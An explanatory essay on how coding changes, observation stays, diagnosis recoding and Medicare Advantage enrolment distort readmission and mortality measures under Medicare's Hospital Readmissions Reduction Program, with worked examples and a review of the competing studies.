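Suppose a hospital discharges 200 patients with heart failure every year. Half of them also have kidney disease, and 40 of those 100 are readmitted within 30 days, compared with 10 of the 100 without it. That makes 50 readmissions a year, a rate of 25%. Neither the patients nor their care changes from year to year. In year 1, the claim form has too few lines, so the hospital records kidney disease for only 60 of the 100 patients who have it. In year 2, a longer form lets it record all 100.

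A researcher fits a model to the pooled data from both years. Patients with a kidney code were readmitted 40% of the time and patients without one 15% of the time, so the researcher uses those rates to calculate the expected readmissions for each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged | 200 | 200 |
| Kidney disease recorded | 60 | 100 |
| Actual readmissions | 50 | 50 |
| Expected readmissions | 45 | 55 |
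| Actual ÷ expected | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Risk-adjusted rate (ratio × 25%) | 27.8% | 22.7% |

The risk-adjusted rate drops by five points, although the same number of patients return. Real effects are smaller, because no single diagnosis accounts for this much of the risk. The researcher can remove the error by ignoring every year 2 code that would not have fitted on the old form. Each year then has 60 kidney codes, 50 expected readmissions and a rate of 25%.

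The error matters less for CMS's own ratio than for comparisons between years, such as those in the studies that credited the HRRP with a large fall in readmissions.

### A longer claim form

In a 2018 study, Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues examined 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014 at 3,259 hospitals covered by the HRRP and 1,115 outside it. They attributed 63% of the reported fall in readmissions to the way hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. The number of secondary diagnoses (those listed besides the main reason for the stay) rose by 39% at HRRP hospitals and by 20% at the others. The team could not tell whether hospitals were exaggerating, making up for earlier under-recording or treating sicker patients, though the gap looks like upcoding.

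In 2019 Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, offered a more mundane explanation, a change in the electronic claim form. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine diagnoses and a tenth line for the cause of an injury. CMS encouraged hospitals to switch by January 2011 to a version with room for 25 diagnoses, and required the switch a year later. The share of admissions listing nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81% in November 2010 to 15% in January 2011, when 70% listed eleven or more.

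The share of admissions with eight diagnoses or fewer hardly changed. The lists that grew were those that had already filled the old form, and they grew within two months. If hospitals had started searching for extra diagnoses to reduce the penalty, some of the short lists should have grown as well.

The team measured the effect on the readmission rate using 7.0 million index admissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia at 3,350 hospitals, from January 2007 to November 2014. They estimated each patient's risk from the previous year's claims twice, once with every available code and once with only the first nine codes on each claim. The two versions of the risk-adjusted rate were practically identical until December 2010 and then diverged. The table gives the change per year in percentage points.

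| Period | All codes | First nine codes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Law passed, no penalties yet | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| Penalties in force | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Extra yearly decline once the law had passed | −1.04 | −0.54 |

The last row shows the programme's apparent effect, which is the difference between the trends before and after Congress passed the law. Limiting the codes to nine reduces this effect by 48%, so the extra decline over the 30 months between the law and the first penalties shrinks from 2.6 percentage points to 1.35. Most of the fall that earlier studies had reported came in those 30 months. The new form was introduced in the tenth month, so the timing of the fall does not clearly separate the law's effect from the form's.

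The longer form also explains most of what looked suspicious in Ibrahim's comparison. Patients with the penalised conditions at HRRP hospitals had more diagnoses, so the old form had left more of them out. The exempt hospitals were small and rural, and their patients had fewer diagnoses, so the longer form made less difference there.

Hospitals also had little room to manipulate the HRRP's own risk score. CMS takes most of the diagnoses from claims in the 12 months before the index admission and excludes many that appear only on the index claim. To make a heart failure patient look sicker, a hospital would have had to add codes to her earlier visits, before anyone knew she would be admitted. Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019), in *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment*, explain that this design was deliberate. Some of them had developed the measures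 for CMS and had worried that a score based on hospital stays alone would encourage hospitals to game it.

A hospital could still record every patient's illnesses more fully, and it has a reason to do so that is unrelated to readmissions, because payment for a stay depends partly on how ill the patient is. But most of this drift seems to have come from the claim form. Each added diagnosis may well have been true, in which case an auditor checking the claims against patients' charts would have found nothing to correct. The error arises only when someone treats a code recorded in 2009 and the same code recorded in 2012 as the same measurement.

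### Testing the nine-code correction

Ody's correction assumes that the first nine codes on the long form are the ones a hospital would have entered on the short form. Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, describe a test of this assumption by Tsugawa and colleagues, who tracked how often hospitals recorded five common conditions, including diabetes and kidney failure, before and after the change. Patients suddenly looked sicker in 2011 when all 24 secondary diagnoses were counted, and healthier when eight were chosen at random. Using the first eight gave the most consistent series, because hospitals tend to list the conditions that matter most for readmission near the top.

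Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, used 48 million discharges from 2,850 hospitals to test whether recorded severity jumped on January 1, 2011, the day the form changed. They counted condition categories, the groups into which CMS sorts diagnosis codes for risk adjustment. The average number of categories per patient rose that day by 17.7% for the penalised conditions and 17.9% for all others. If hospitals had been responding to the penalty, the rise should have been larger for the penalised conditions. The patients' average age did not jump.

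The additional codes carried a little information about patients. Sukul and colleagues measured this with the C statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who was readmitted than to one who was not (50% is guessing). For the penalised conditions, adding the categories to a basic model raised the C statistic from 56.2% to 60.3% before the change. After the change, when hospitals were recording nearly a fifth more conditions, adding the categories raised it from 56.3% to 61.3%, a gain about one point larger.

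Sukul and colleagues found two possible signs that hospitals added codes deliberately. Larger hospitals added more codes than smaller ones, although they may also have had sicker patients whose diagnosis lists had been cut off by the old form. And once a hospital qualified for federal payments for using electronic records, its patients with penalised conditions gained an average of 0.195 categories, while other patients lost 0.016. The team suggests that the HRRP gave hospitals a reason to add codes and the new software gave them a way to do it. That is reasonable, but the form change had added 0.445 categories per patient for the same conditions, more than twice as much. The team also counted codes on the discharge claim, many of which the HRRP's score leaves out.

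Two other teams dispute that the longer form affected the readmission rate much. Khera and colleagues argue that a diagnosis missing from a crowded hospital claim will often appear on another bill from the same year. They found that the longer form raised patients' measured risk of readmission when they used inpatient claims alone, but not significantly when they added all outpatient claims and doctors' bills, as CMS does. Ody's team had included outpatient claims, but not the full set.

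*Association Between Diagnosis Code Expansion and Changes in 30-Day Risk-Adjusted Outcomes* (Gilstrap, Wadhera and colleagues, 2021) studied 2.2 million hospital stays for heart attack and heart failure. The longer claim form raised the average number of diagnoses in heart attack patients' inpatient claims by 39%, from 14.1 to 19.6. The number of condition categories rose only from 4.0 to 4.4, because many codes fall into a category the patient already has. For heart failure in 2013, the risk-adjusted readmission rate was 19.97% when calculated from nine codes per claim and 19.87% when calculated from all codes.

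That gap of 0.10 points was not statistically significant. More importantly, it is much smaller than the gap of about 1.25 points that Ody's slopes imply by the autumn of 2012. The missing doctors' bills cannot fully explain the difference, because Gilstrap's 0.10 comes from inpatient claims alone. Gilstrap and colleagues also tested CMS's method and again found almost no effect, but that result is weaker evidence because the method multiplies each hospital's ratio by the year's unadjusted national rate. The national trend should therefore follow the unadjusted rate almost regardless of the codes.

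The 48% therefore depends on how researchers adjust for risk. Ody's team built its rates to match those in the earlier studies, so the figure is best read as an estimate of the error in those studies. The error could be much smaller in a dataset with different claims and a different risk-adjustment model.

### No effect, or half the effect?

Ody's figures still show an extra fall of 1.35 points after the correction. To test whether the HRRP caused it, the team compared the penalised conditions with other conditions at the same hospitals, and with the same conditions at critical access hospitals, which are exempt from the programme.

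Over the 30 months, the readmission rate for the penalised conditions fell by 0.54 percentage points more than the rate for other conditions. The difference from the exempt hospitals was 0.18 points and not significant. But the penalised conditions started from a higher rate, so the same proportional improvement would lower their rate by more points. If a general improvement prevents one readmission in ten everywhere, a rate of 20% falls by two points and a rate of 15% by one and a half. When Ody and colleagues compared percentage changes instead of percentage points, they found no significant difference from either comparison group.

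The same arithmetic applies to the 2016 study that started the dispute about observation stays. In that study, readmission rates fell by 3.7 percentage points for target conditions (from 21.5%) and by 2.2 points for other conditions (from 15.3%), a gap of 1.5 points. Relative to the starting rates, the falls were 17% and 14%. If the rate for target conditions had also fallen by 14%, it would still have dropped by about 3.1 points, so more than half of the gap reflects the higher starting rate.

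Ody and colleagues give two possible explanations. The HRRP may have had no effect, in which case something else was lowering readmissions everywhere. Or it may have led hospitals to change care for all their patients, reducing readmissions across the system by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed. Their comparisons can't distinguish between the two, because readmissions would fall by similar amounts in every group either way. The second explanation is plausible within a hospital, where a nurse who phones patients after discharge may phone all of them, not only those with conditions Medicare penalises. It is less plausible for the critical access hospitals, which faced no penalty and would have had to copy the others.

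Ody and Cutler, two members of the team, leaned towards a small favourable effect in their commentary a few months later. They relied on two newer studies that compared hospitals by their exposure to the penalty. One estimated an additional fall of about 0.35 points, and the other about 1 point.

### Fuller records or sicker patients?

The unadjusted readmission rate doesn't depend on diagnosis codes in this way. MedPAC followed it to 2017 in an update to its 2018 report and found that it had stopped falling, with most of the decline coming before 2014. From 2014 to 2017, the unadjusted rate for heart failure stayed between 21.3% and 21.6%, while the risk-adjusted rates for the penalised conditions kept falling.

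The update also corrected MedPAC's earlier report that the unadjusted rate for all conditions fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.0% in 2016. MedPAC had left out readmissions that happened after the end of fiscal 2016, so patients discharged in the last weeks of that year were not tracked for a full 30 days. The correct figure for 2016 was 15.6%, which reduces the fall from 1.7 points to 1.1. The 0.6-point error was as large as some of the effects that researchers were disputing.

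A flat unadjusted rate after 2014 would mean that care was still improving if patients really were sicker, but not if hospitals were only recording more diagnoses. MedPAC believes that both happened, and it looked for evidence that did not depend on diagnosis codes. Between 2010 and 2017, first admissions per head fell by 9.1% for heart failure and 21.9% for pneumonia, probably because doctors were treating milder cases outside hospital. The share of heart failure patients who went home without any nursing support fell from 49.1% to 45.1%, and more went to hospices, nursing facilities or home with a visiting nurse. Their average age rose slightly, from 80.5 to 80.8.

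Some of this could reflect new habits in arranging care after discharge, and ageing of three-tenths of a year is small. But the direction is consistent, which is a reason for caution with the nine-code correction. That correction can also hide a real increase in illness if the new diagnoses are listed after the ninth code. MedPAC could not say how much of the continued fall was due to coding and how much to better care.

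### Pneumonia, sepsis and the main diagnosis

Secondary diagnoses affect the expected number of readmissions, but the main diagnosis decides whether a patient is in the measure. Someone with severe pneumonia may also have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital has to choose which to list as the main diagnosis. Until October 2015, the HRRP's pneumonia group excluded patients listed under sepsis, so a hospital that readily listed such patients under sepsis could move its sickest patients out of the group and look better. *Variation in Diagnostic Coding of Patients With Pneumonia* (2014), a study of 329 hospitals, raised this concern about published death rates for pneumonia, which also excluded patients listed under sepsis.

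At the hospitals in Sukul's study, discharges with a main diagnosis of sepsis rose from 228,000 in 2008 to 410,000 in 2014, while those with a main diagnosis of pneumonia fell from 325,000 to 259,000. Sepsis has causes other than pneumonia, so these totals don't show how many patients hospitals moved from the pneumonia category to the sepsis category.

Buxbaum, Lindenauer and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in coding of pneumonia*, tested whether such recoding explained the fall in readmissions. They calculated the readmission rate for the HRRP's original, narrow pneumonia group (2.3 million discharges between 2008 and 2015) and for a broad group of 3.6 million. The broad group also included certain patients with sepsis and those with aspiration pneumonia, which people get when food or fluid enters the lungs. Moving a patient between these codes changes the narrow group but not the broad one.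 If recoding had produced the fall, the broad group's rate should have fallen less than the narrow group's. The table gives the adjusted change per year in percentage points.

| Period | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Law passed, no penalties yet | −1.07 | −1.28 |
| Penalties in force | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The broad rate fell more, so changes in the main diagnosis, one suspected form of gaming, do not explain the decline. The longer claim form could still have had an effect, because extra secondary diagnoses could have lowered both adjusted rates.

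CMS adopted the broad definition in October 2015, which closed this loophole but also changed which patients the pneumonia label covers. By Buxbaum's counts, the broad group is 58% larger, so a developer who combines HRRP pneumonia files from before and after that date is mixing two different populations under one label.

A change in coding instructions can be just as disruptive. In the third quarter of 2016, new guidance told hospitals to list COPD as the main diagnosis whenever a patient had both a COPD flare-up and a lung infection. Previously, hospitals had listed whichever condition was chiefly responsible for the admission. According to MedPAC, COPD cases rose by 71,000 from 2016 to 2017 and pneumonia cases fell by 50,000. Reported death rates rose in both groups, but the combined rate fell from 14.0% to 13.9%.

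MedPAC suggests that the reclassified patients were at lower risk than most pneumonia patients but at higher risk than most COPD patients. Suppose the pneumonia group has 100 patients with a 20% risk of death and 100 with a 10% risk, an average of 15%, and the COPD group has 100 patients with a 6% risk. If the hospital reclassifies the patients with the 10% risk as COPD, the average rises to 20% for pneumonia and 8% for COPD, although the same 36 people die. Hospitals record death about as reliably as any outcome, but the published rates still changed because the instruction had changed which patients were in each group. A second instruction partly reversed this at the end of 2017, so the disturbance lasted about a year.

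Under the rule that CMS issued on July 31, 2026, the new sepsis measure will start to count towards penalties in fiscal 2030. For fiscal 2028 and 2029, hospitals will receive confidential reports estimating how it would affect their payments. If CMS keeps to its present timetable, the fiscal 2030 penalties will cover patients discharged between July 2026 and June 2028. Hospitals are therefore already treating and coding patients who will count towards the first penalties, and most of that period will be over before many hospitals see an estimate.

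The new measure also changes which coding choices matter. Coding a very ill pneumonia patient under sepsis will move that patient from one penalised group to another. A stay for a severe urinary infection will count as an HRRP index admission only if it is coded as sepsis. Sepsis records from before July 2026 will be a useful baseline for checking whether hospitals change when they code an infection as sepsis.

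### When healthier patients join private plans

Patient mix can also change without any change in how hospitals code. People who join Medicare Advantage's private plans tend to be healthier than those who stay in traditional Medicare, even when their recorded diagnoses are the same. Until fiscal 2027 the HRRP excluded Medicare Advantage patients, so it assessed hospitals in areas where many people had joined private plans on the sicker patients who stayed in traditional Medicare.

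Suppose that 100 patients all have the same diagnosis codes, but 50 have mild disease and return to hospital 10% of the time, while 50 have severe disease and return 30% of the time. Twenty patients return, which matches a national model's prediction. If 30 of the mild cases join private plans, 70 patients remain in the count and 17 of them return. The model still predicts 20% of 70, or 14, so the hospital's ratio of actual to predicted returns rises from 1.00 to 1.21, even though nobody's health or care has changed and every remaining patient's label is correct.

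Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, estimated how this affects the penalties. Using data for 3,203 hospitals from fiscal 2019 to 2022, they measured how a hospital's excess readmission ratio varied with its share of private-plan patients, after adjusting for county, hospital size, teaching status, local poverty and education, and other factors. They then removed the part of the ratio associated with private-plan share and recalculated the penalties.

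With that correction, hospitals in the fifth with the fewest private-plan patients would pay an average of $30,736 more a year, and those in the fifth with the most would pay $26,915 less. Across all hospitals, the correction would redistribute between $284 million and $297 million a year, more than half of all HRRP penalties. The averages understate the effect on individual hospitals, because within each fifth some would gain and others would lose.

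The peer groups that CMS introduced in fiscal 2019 did not reduce the distortion, because a hospital's share of poor patients is only modestly related to private-plan enrolment.

These figures depend on using private-plan share as a stand-in for unrecorded illness, and Chopra and colleagues warn against reading them as cause and effect. Hospitals with many private-plan patients are larger and more often urban than those with few. If they also provide worse care in ways the researchers' controls miss, the correction would excuse them for some readmissions they could have prevented. The researchers think they more likely underestimated the distortion, because enrolment is an imperfect measure of unrecorded illness.

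CMS has addressed much of this problem by counting private-plan patients from fiscal 2027, so a patient who switches to a private plan now stays in the measure. But Chopra and colleagues point out that the plans' records are less complete than traditional Medicare claims. The records also reflect different coding practices, partly because insurers have their own financial reasons to record diagnoses. The expected number of readmissions now depends on both sets of records, and two equally sick patients may have different codes because they have different insurance.

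## Was any of the fall real, and did patients fare better?

Sabbatini's recount of observation stays and Ody and colleagues' recount of diagnosis codes each removed about half of the improvement they examined. The rest could reflect better care, or hospitals admitting fewer of the patients who came back.

### MedPAC's case for a real change

Congress ordered MedPAC to examine whether hospitals had cut readmissions by moving patients into observation and emergency departments. The resulting *Mandated report* (2018) started with unadjusted readmission rates, which hospitals cannot lower by recording more diagnoses. Between 2010 and 2016, these rates fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, but by only 0.7 for conditions outside the programme, according to figures corrected in 2019. Higher starting rates do not explain the gap, because the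 proportional fall was also larger, at 13.2% for the five conditions then in the programme and 4.5% for the others.

Changes in patient mix may explain more of the gap. Admissions per head fell by 17% overall, compared with 8% for heart attack, 11% for pneumonia and 14% for heart failure. If the mildest cases were the first to stop being admitted, the remaining patients would have become sicker faster in the unpenalised group than in the penalised one, which would have slowed the fall in the unpenalised group's unadjusted rate. After risk adjustment, the two falls are much closer, at 14.9% and 13.0%.

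Heart attacks provide a cleaner test because doctors have little choice about admitting someone whose heart tracing shows one, so the mix of patients should have changed little. If the fall had come only from hospitals recording more diagnoses, the adjusted rate would have fallen faster than the unadjusted one. Instead, the two stayed close after 2010 and both ended near 16%. Extra recording is therefore a poor explanation for the fall in heart attack readmissions.

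Observation stays are harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall. The table shows MedPAC's risk-adjusted changes from 2010 to 2016, in percentage points, as more kinds of return to hospital are counted.

| First stay | Readmission | Readmission or observation | Any return, including emergency visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five programme conditions | −2.8 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Other conditions | −2.2 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
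| Pneumonia | −2.6 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| Heart failure | −3.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Heart attack | −3.4 | −1.7 | +0.7 |

The rise in observation stays cancels about 40% of the fall in readmissions for the programme's conditions, though MedPAC described this offset as small. It also reduces the gap between their fall and the smaller fall for other conditions from 0.6 points to 0.2. Fewer patients were readmitted, but slightly more came back to the hospital in some form.

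MedPAC argued that the programme had not caused most of this growth, because observation and emergency visits were also rising among people who had not recently been in hospital. From 2011 to 2013, observation stays of at least 24 hours grew by 22.2% among recently discharged patients and by 22.1% per Medicare beneficiary overall. Visits soon after a discharge made up 4.61% of all emergency visits in 2010 and 4.66% in 2016. MedPAC reasoned that this share should have risen if hospitals had been diverting returning patients to the emergency department.

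The comparison of emergency visits does not account for the fall in admissions. If fewer people were leaving hospital but they still made up the same share of emergency visits, each of them had become more likely to make one. By MedPAC's own rates, emergency visits followed 5.1% of discharges in 2010 and 7.1% in 2016, a 39% increase, while emergency visits per head rose by 15%. Over the same years, the share of discharges followed by observation more than doubled, from 0.7% to 1.6%, while observation stays per head rose by 63%.

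Sicker patients would account for some of the difference. About three-quarters of the increase in emergency visits also came in 2012 alone, which looks more like a change in the data than in what patients did. MedPAC's argument therefore supports a general move towards outpatient care, but it does not rule out an extra shift among recently discharged patients.

### Comparing hospitals by their risk of a penalty

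National trends reflect both the programme and everything else that changed in those years. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, tried to isolate the programme's effect by comparing hospitals at high risk of a penalty with those at low risk.

Simply comparing penalised with unpenalised hospitals would be misleading. Some hospitals were penalised because of an unlucky run of readmissions, and their rates would have fallen afterwards whatever they did. In Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, Gupta explains that the solution is to predict each hospital's risk of a penalty from its quality and patients in 2006–07, before the law existed, so that bad luck in 2010 cannot affect the prediction. The method still assumes that hospitals with high and low predicted risk would have followed parallel trends without the programme.

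On this estimate, hospitals' responses to the penalty account for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. Better care accounts for about half of the decrease, and selective admission of returning patients for the rest. If that split applies to the part caused by the penalty, roughly a third of the whole fall came from better care in response to the penalty, a third from selective admission and a third from other causes.

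In an earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta found evidence of selective admission. Admissions fell substantially among returning patients who could trigger a financial penalty, but not among those who could not. There was also suggestive evidence that the affected patients were harmed.

Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, dispute the size of these effects. They quote Gupta's published estimates of the penalty's effect as 3.5 percentage points for heart attack, 1.0 for heart failure and 2.8 for pneumonia. They redid the analysis and found that, for heart attack and heart failure, hospitals with high and low readmission rates in 2006–07 were already on different trends before the penalties. Only the pneumonia result passed their test.

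They also consider the effects implausibly large. Their version of Gupta's method implies a 22% reduction in heart attack readmissions, although by one estimate only 27% of readmissions are preventable. This objection is weaker if half of the decrease came from selective admission, because a hospital can decline to admit a patient whose return it could not have prevented.

Ziedan and Kaestner's own method uses the threshold where fines begin. Under the original rules, a hospital with a ratio of 1 or less paid nothing, and above 1 the fine grew with the ratio. If bigger fines reduce readmissions, a graph of later readmissions against the ratio should bend at 1. They found little effect. However, hospitals just below 1 also have reason to worry about the next fine, and this test would miss a response that hospitals on both sides of the threshold shared.

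Other comparisons give mixed results. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* found that hospitals with larger penalties in 2016 had larger falls in excess readmissions by 2019, about a third of which was regression to the mean. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no greater fall at hospitals where Medicare patients filled more of the beds. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the fine in dollars depends mainly on revenue from the penalised conditions, and total Medicare revenue roughly cancels out of the formula, as Gupta (2020) shows in *Online Appendix*.

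*The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, by Gupta, David and Kim, provides direct evidence that the penalty changed care outside the hospital. A large home health care firm gave more care to heart patients from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty, but the additional care does not appear to have reduced these patients' readmissions.

More recent evidence from Lebanon is also mixed. In 2018, the country's health ministry added readmissions to its formula for paying hospitals. *Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon* (December 2024) found fewer readmissions after strokes and gallbladder removals, but no effect for pneumonia or general cases.

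### Deaths as a check

Deaths are much harder to reclassify than hospital stays. Researchers can take the date of death from Medicare's enrolment files instead of the hospital's bill, so an observation order or a new diagnosis code cannot change it. Hospitals still have a financial interest in these figures because a separate Medicare programme began scoring them on deaths from the same conditions in 2013–14, according to Gupta. They can also influence which patients are admitted and therefore counted.

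Checking death rates detects only some kinds of gaming. More patients should die if a hospital sends home people who need a bed, but the death rate should stay the same if it treats them in that bed and records the stay as observation rather than a readmission. A steady death rate is therefore reassuring about patients' safety, but it does not show that the readmission labels are correct.

Concern about deaths grew in 2017, when a different Gupta and colleagues published a study of 115,245 heart failure discharges from 416 hospitals in a voluntary registry. According to MedPAC, the one-year death rate rose from 34.5% to 38.1% after the programme began, or from 31.3% to 36.3% after risk adjustment.

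In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2018), Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues examined 8.3 million hospital stays between April 2005 and March 2015. They divided the decade into four 30-month periods: two before the law, one between the law and the penalties, and one after the penalties began. The table shows the change in the death rate within 30 days of discharge from each period to the next, in percentage points.

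| Condition | Between the two periods before the law | After the law passed | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | No significant change |

For heart failure and pneumonia, deaths rose significantly faster than they had before the law. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted. This could be because hospitals were sending home people who needed to be admitted, or because more dying patients were choosing to stay at home or in a hospice.

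Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, used much the same Medicare population and found no evidence that the programme had increased deaths. Deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007 for heart failure and since 2006 for pneumonia, and the pace did not change significantly when Congress passed the law or when the penalties started.

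### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether studies count deaths in hospital. Khera and colleagues found that, between 2006 and 2014, deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5% of heart failure stays, while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. Per 1,000 patients, that is about 8 fewer deaths in hospital and 18 more afterwards, a net increase of 10. A study that counts only deaths after discharge would include the 18 additional deaths but not the offsetting fall in hospital deaths. Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of admission and found no significant increase relative to earlier trends for any of the three conditions.

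The choice of baseline also matters because Wadhera's team averaged deaths over 30-month periods, the first ending in September 2007. If deaths began to rise during that period, the average hides when the rise began, and the change to the next period understates how fast deaths were rising by 2010. A rise that continued at the same rate would then look like an acceleration. Khera's team estimated monthly trends from January 2006, which makes it easier to see when deaths began to rise.

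For heart failure, Khera's and Wadhera's results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Khera's data, the adjusted death rate after discharge rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the law and by 0.010 a month after it. The difference is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.015), but the data do not rule out a small increase in deaths. If the difference is real, it added about 0.18 points to the death rate by the end of the 30 months between the law and the penalties. For pneumonia the results do conflict, because Khera found that the rise stopped after the law passed, while Wadhera found that it sped up.

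Heart failure admissions per head fell 14%, so the patients still admitted were probably sicker. MedPAC reports that the share who needed intensive care rose from 34.3% in 2010 to 35.8% in 2016. In Khera's study, 12.7% of heart failure patients in 2006 died in hospital or within 30 days of leaving it. If the mildest 14% had not been admitted, and their risk was half the average, the death rate among the rest would have been 13.7%, with no change in anyone's risk. The actual rate in 2014 was 13.6%. The risk assumed for the milder patients is invented, but the example shows that a plausible change in admissions could produce the whole increase.

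Risk adjustment should remove this effect, but it depends on recorded diagnoses. In the registry study, the adjusted death rate rose more than the unadjusted one, so the model must have predicted a lower risk of death for the later patients. MedPAC found this hard to believe, because the later patients were older on average (80.9 years against 80.1) and more of them went to a hospice (4.6% against 2.5%). When the registry study excluded hospice patients, the increase in deaths within 30 days was no longer significant, and the increase within a year shrank but remained.

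MedPAC's analysis counted deaths in hospital and in the 30 days after discharge. From 2010 to 2016, the unadjusted death rate rose for heart failure but fell for heart attack and pneumonia, and the adjusted rate fell for all three. Hospitals that reduced readmissions more also tended to reduce deaths slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.066. Coding alone could produce a correlation like this, because recording more diagnoses lowers a hospital's adjusted rates of both readmission and death.

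Gupta compares hospitals with one another, so a nationwide change in patients is less likely to distort the results. Before publication, Penn LDI reported estimates that the death rate for heart attack patients fell by about 0.45 percentage points within 30 days, significant only at the 10% level, and by 1.3 points within a year. There was no meaningful effect for heart failure or pneumonia. The heart attack result still depends on the trends that Ziedan and Kaestner questioned.

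On balance, the evidence does not show that the programme increased deaths overall, although a small increase for heart failure remains possible. The only evidence that patients lived longer is for heart attacks, and even there readmissions are a poor guide to who benefited. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared deaths after a heart attack with what earlier trends predicted. By the penalty period, the death rate was 1.52 points lower than predicted for Black patients and about as predicted for white patients, although readmissions had followed similar trends in both groups.

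### Several reasons for the same label

Better care and gaming can produce identical labels, even within one hospital. For example, three heart failure patients who would all have been readmitted in 2009 could all be labelled 0 (not readmitted) in a 2013 dataset, some because of better care and others because of gaming.

| What happened in 2013 | Back in a hospital bed? | Label | Did the patient fare better? |
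|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist corrected a dose before discharge, and the patient stayed well | No | 0 | Yes |
| The patient returned breathless, and the emergency department sent him home | No | 0 | Unknown |
| The patient returned and spent two days on the ward under observation | Yes | 0 | Probably not |

Each of these patients lowers the hospital's readmission rate by the same amount. If the man discharged from the emergency department dies at home a week later, his label is still 0.

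## Do records kept by other institutions change in the same way?

Other institutions besides hospitals also keep records that affect how they are paid or judged. Private Medicare insurers earn more when their members' records list more illnesses. Police forces are judged on crime figures that their own officers record, and schools have faced sanctions over the results of tests that their own teachers handed out and collected.

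| Record | Who writes it | What they gain | Room for judgement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | The hospital | A smaller fine | Inpatient or observation status, and which diagnoses to list | Auditors, mainly looking for unnecessary inpatient stays |
| Illnesses of a private-plan member | Doctors and the insurer's own reviewers | A higher payment for each added condition | Whether an old, mild or suspected condition counts | Medicare, by comparing some records with patients' charts |
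| Crime | The police force | Better figures for the force and its commanders | Whether an event was a crime, and which one | The force's own staff, with outside inspections in some periods |
| Multiple-choice test | Pupils, but teachers handle the answer sheets | The school avoids sanctions | None | In 1990s Chicago, hardly anyone |

### Insurers paid by the diagnosis

Medicare pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, adjusted by a risk score that depends on age, sex and recorded diagnoses. In an example from MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an insurer would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if his record also listed vascular disease.

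Unlike the readmission penalty, which rewards a hospital when an event is missing from the record, this formula rewards an insurer when a diagnosis is added. A developer who uses the diagnoses as labels should therefore expect too many positive labels from private plans. They should expect too few from traditional Medicare, which mostly pays doctors for procedures and gives them little reason to list every illness. Because both sets of records can be wrong, a gap between them does not show which is more accurate.

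Comparing the two groups directly is also misleading, because healthier people tend to choose private plans. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by studying whole counties. If a tenth of a county's Medicare population moves from traditional Medicare to private plans, and those plans record risk scores 6% higher for the same people, the county's average recorded score rises by 0.6% even though its average health has not changed. They compared changes in counties' scores with changes in private enrolment, and estimated that private plans produced scores 6% to 16% higher than traditional Medicare would have for the same people. The gap was larger when the insurer and the doctors belonged to the same organisation. The method assumes that people in a county did not happen to become sicker as private enrolment grew.

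MedPAC compares people in private plans with people in traditional Medicare who match on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution, and assumes that the two groups are equally ill on average. It estimates that private plans' scores were 14% too high in 2024 and projects that they will be 10% too high in 2026. CMS cuts all private plans' scores by 5.9% to allow for this, which leaves them about 4% too high and costs Medicare $22 billion in 2026. MedPAC puts the total cost from 2007 to 2026 at $233 billion.

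These projections can change a lot in a year. In 2025 MedPAC projected a gap of 16% for that year, but it has since lowered the estimate to 12%. In *MedPAC*, a memo for an industry group, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the gap at only 1.5% to 2%. However, MedPAC lists several recent academic studies with slightly higher estimates than its own.

Laboratory results can be used to check diagnoses without relying on billing. According to MedPAC, Oseran and colleagues (2025) used them and medical records to compare people of similar age and sex, and found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. A different team found that the records used to set private plans' payments showed obesity 96% more often, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often, than records for traditional Medicare. Much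 of that difference must come from how conditions are recorded. Some of the additional codes may still be accurate, since a doctor in traditional Medicare can easily leave obesity off a bill.

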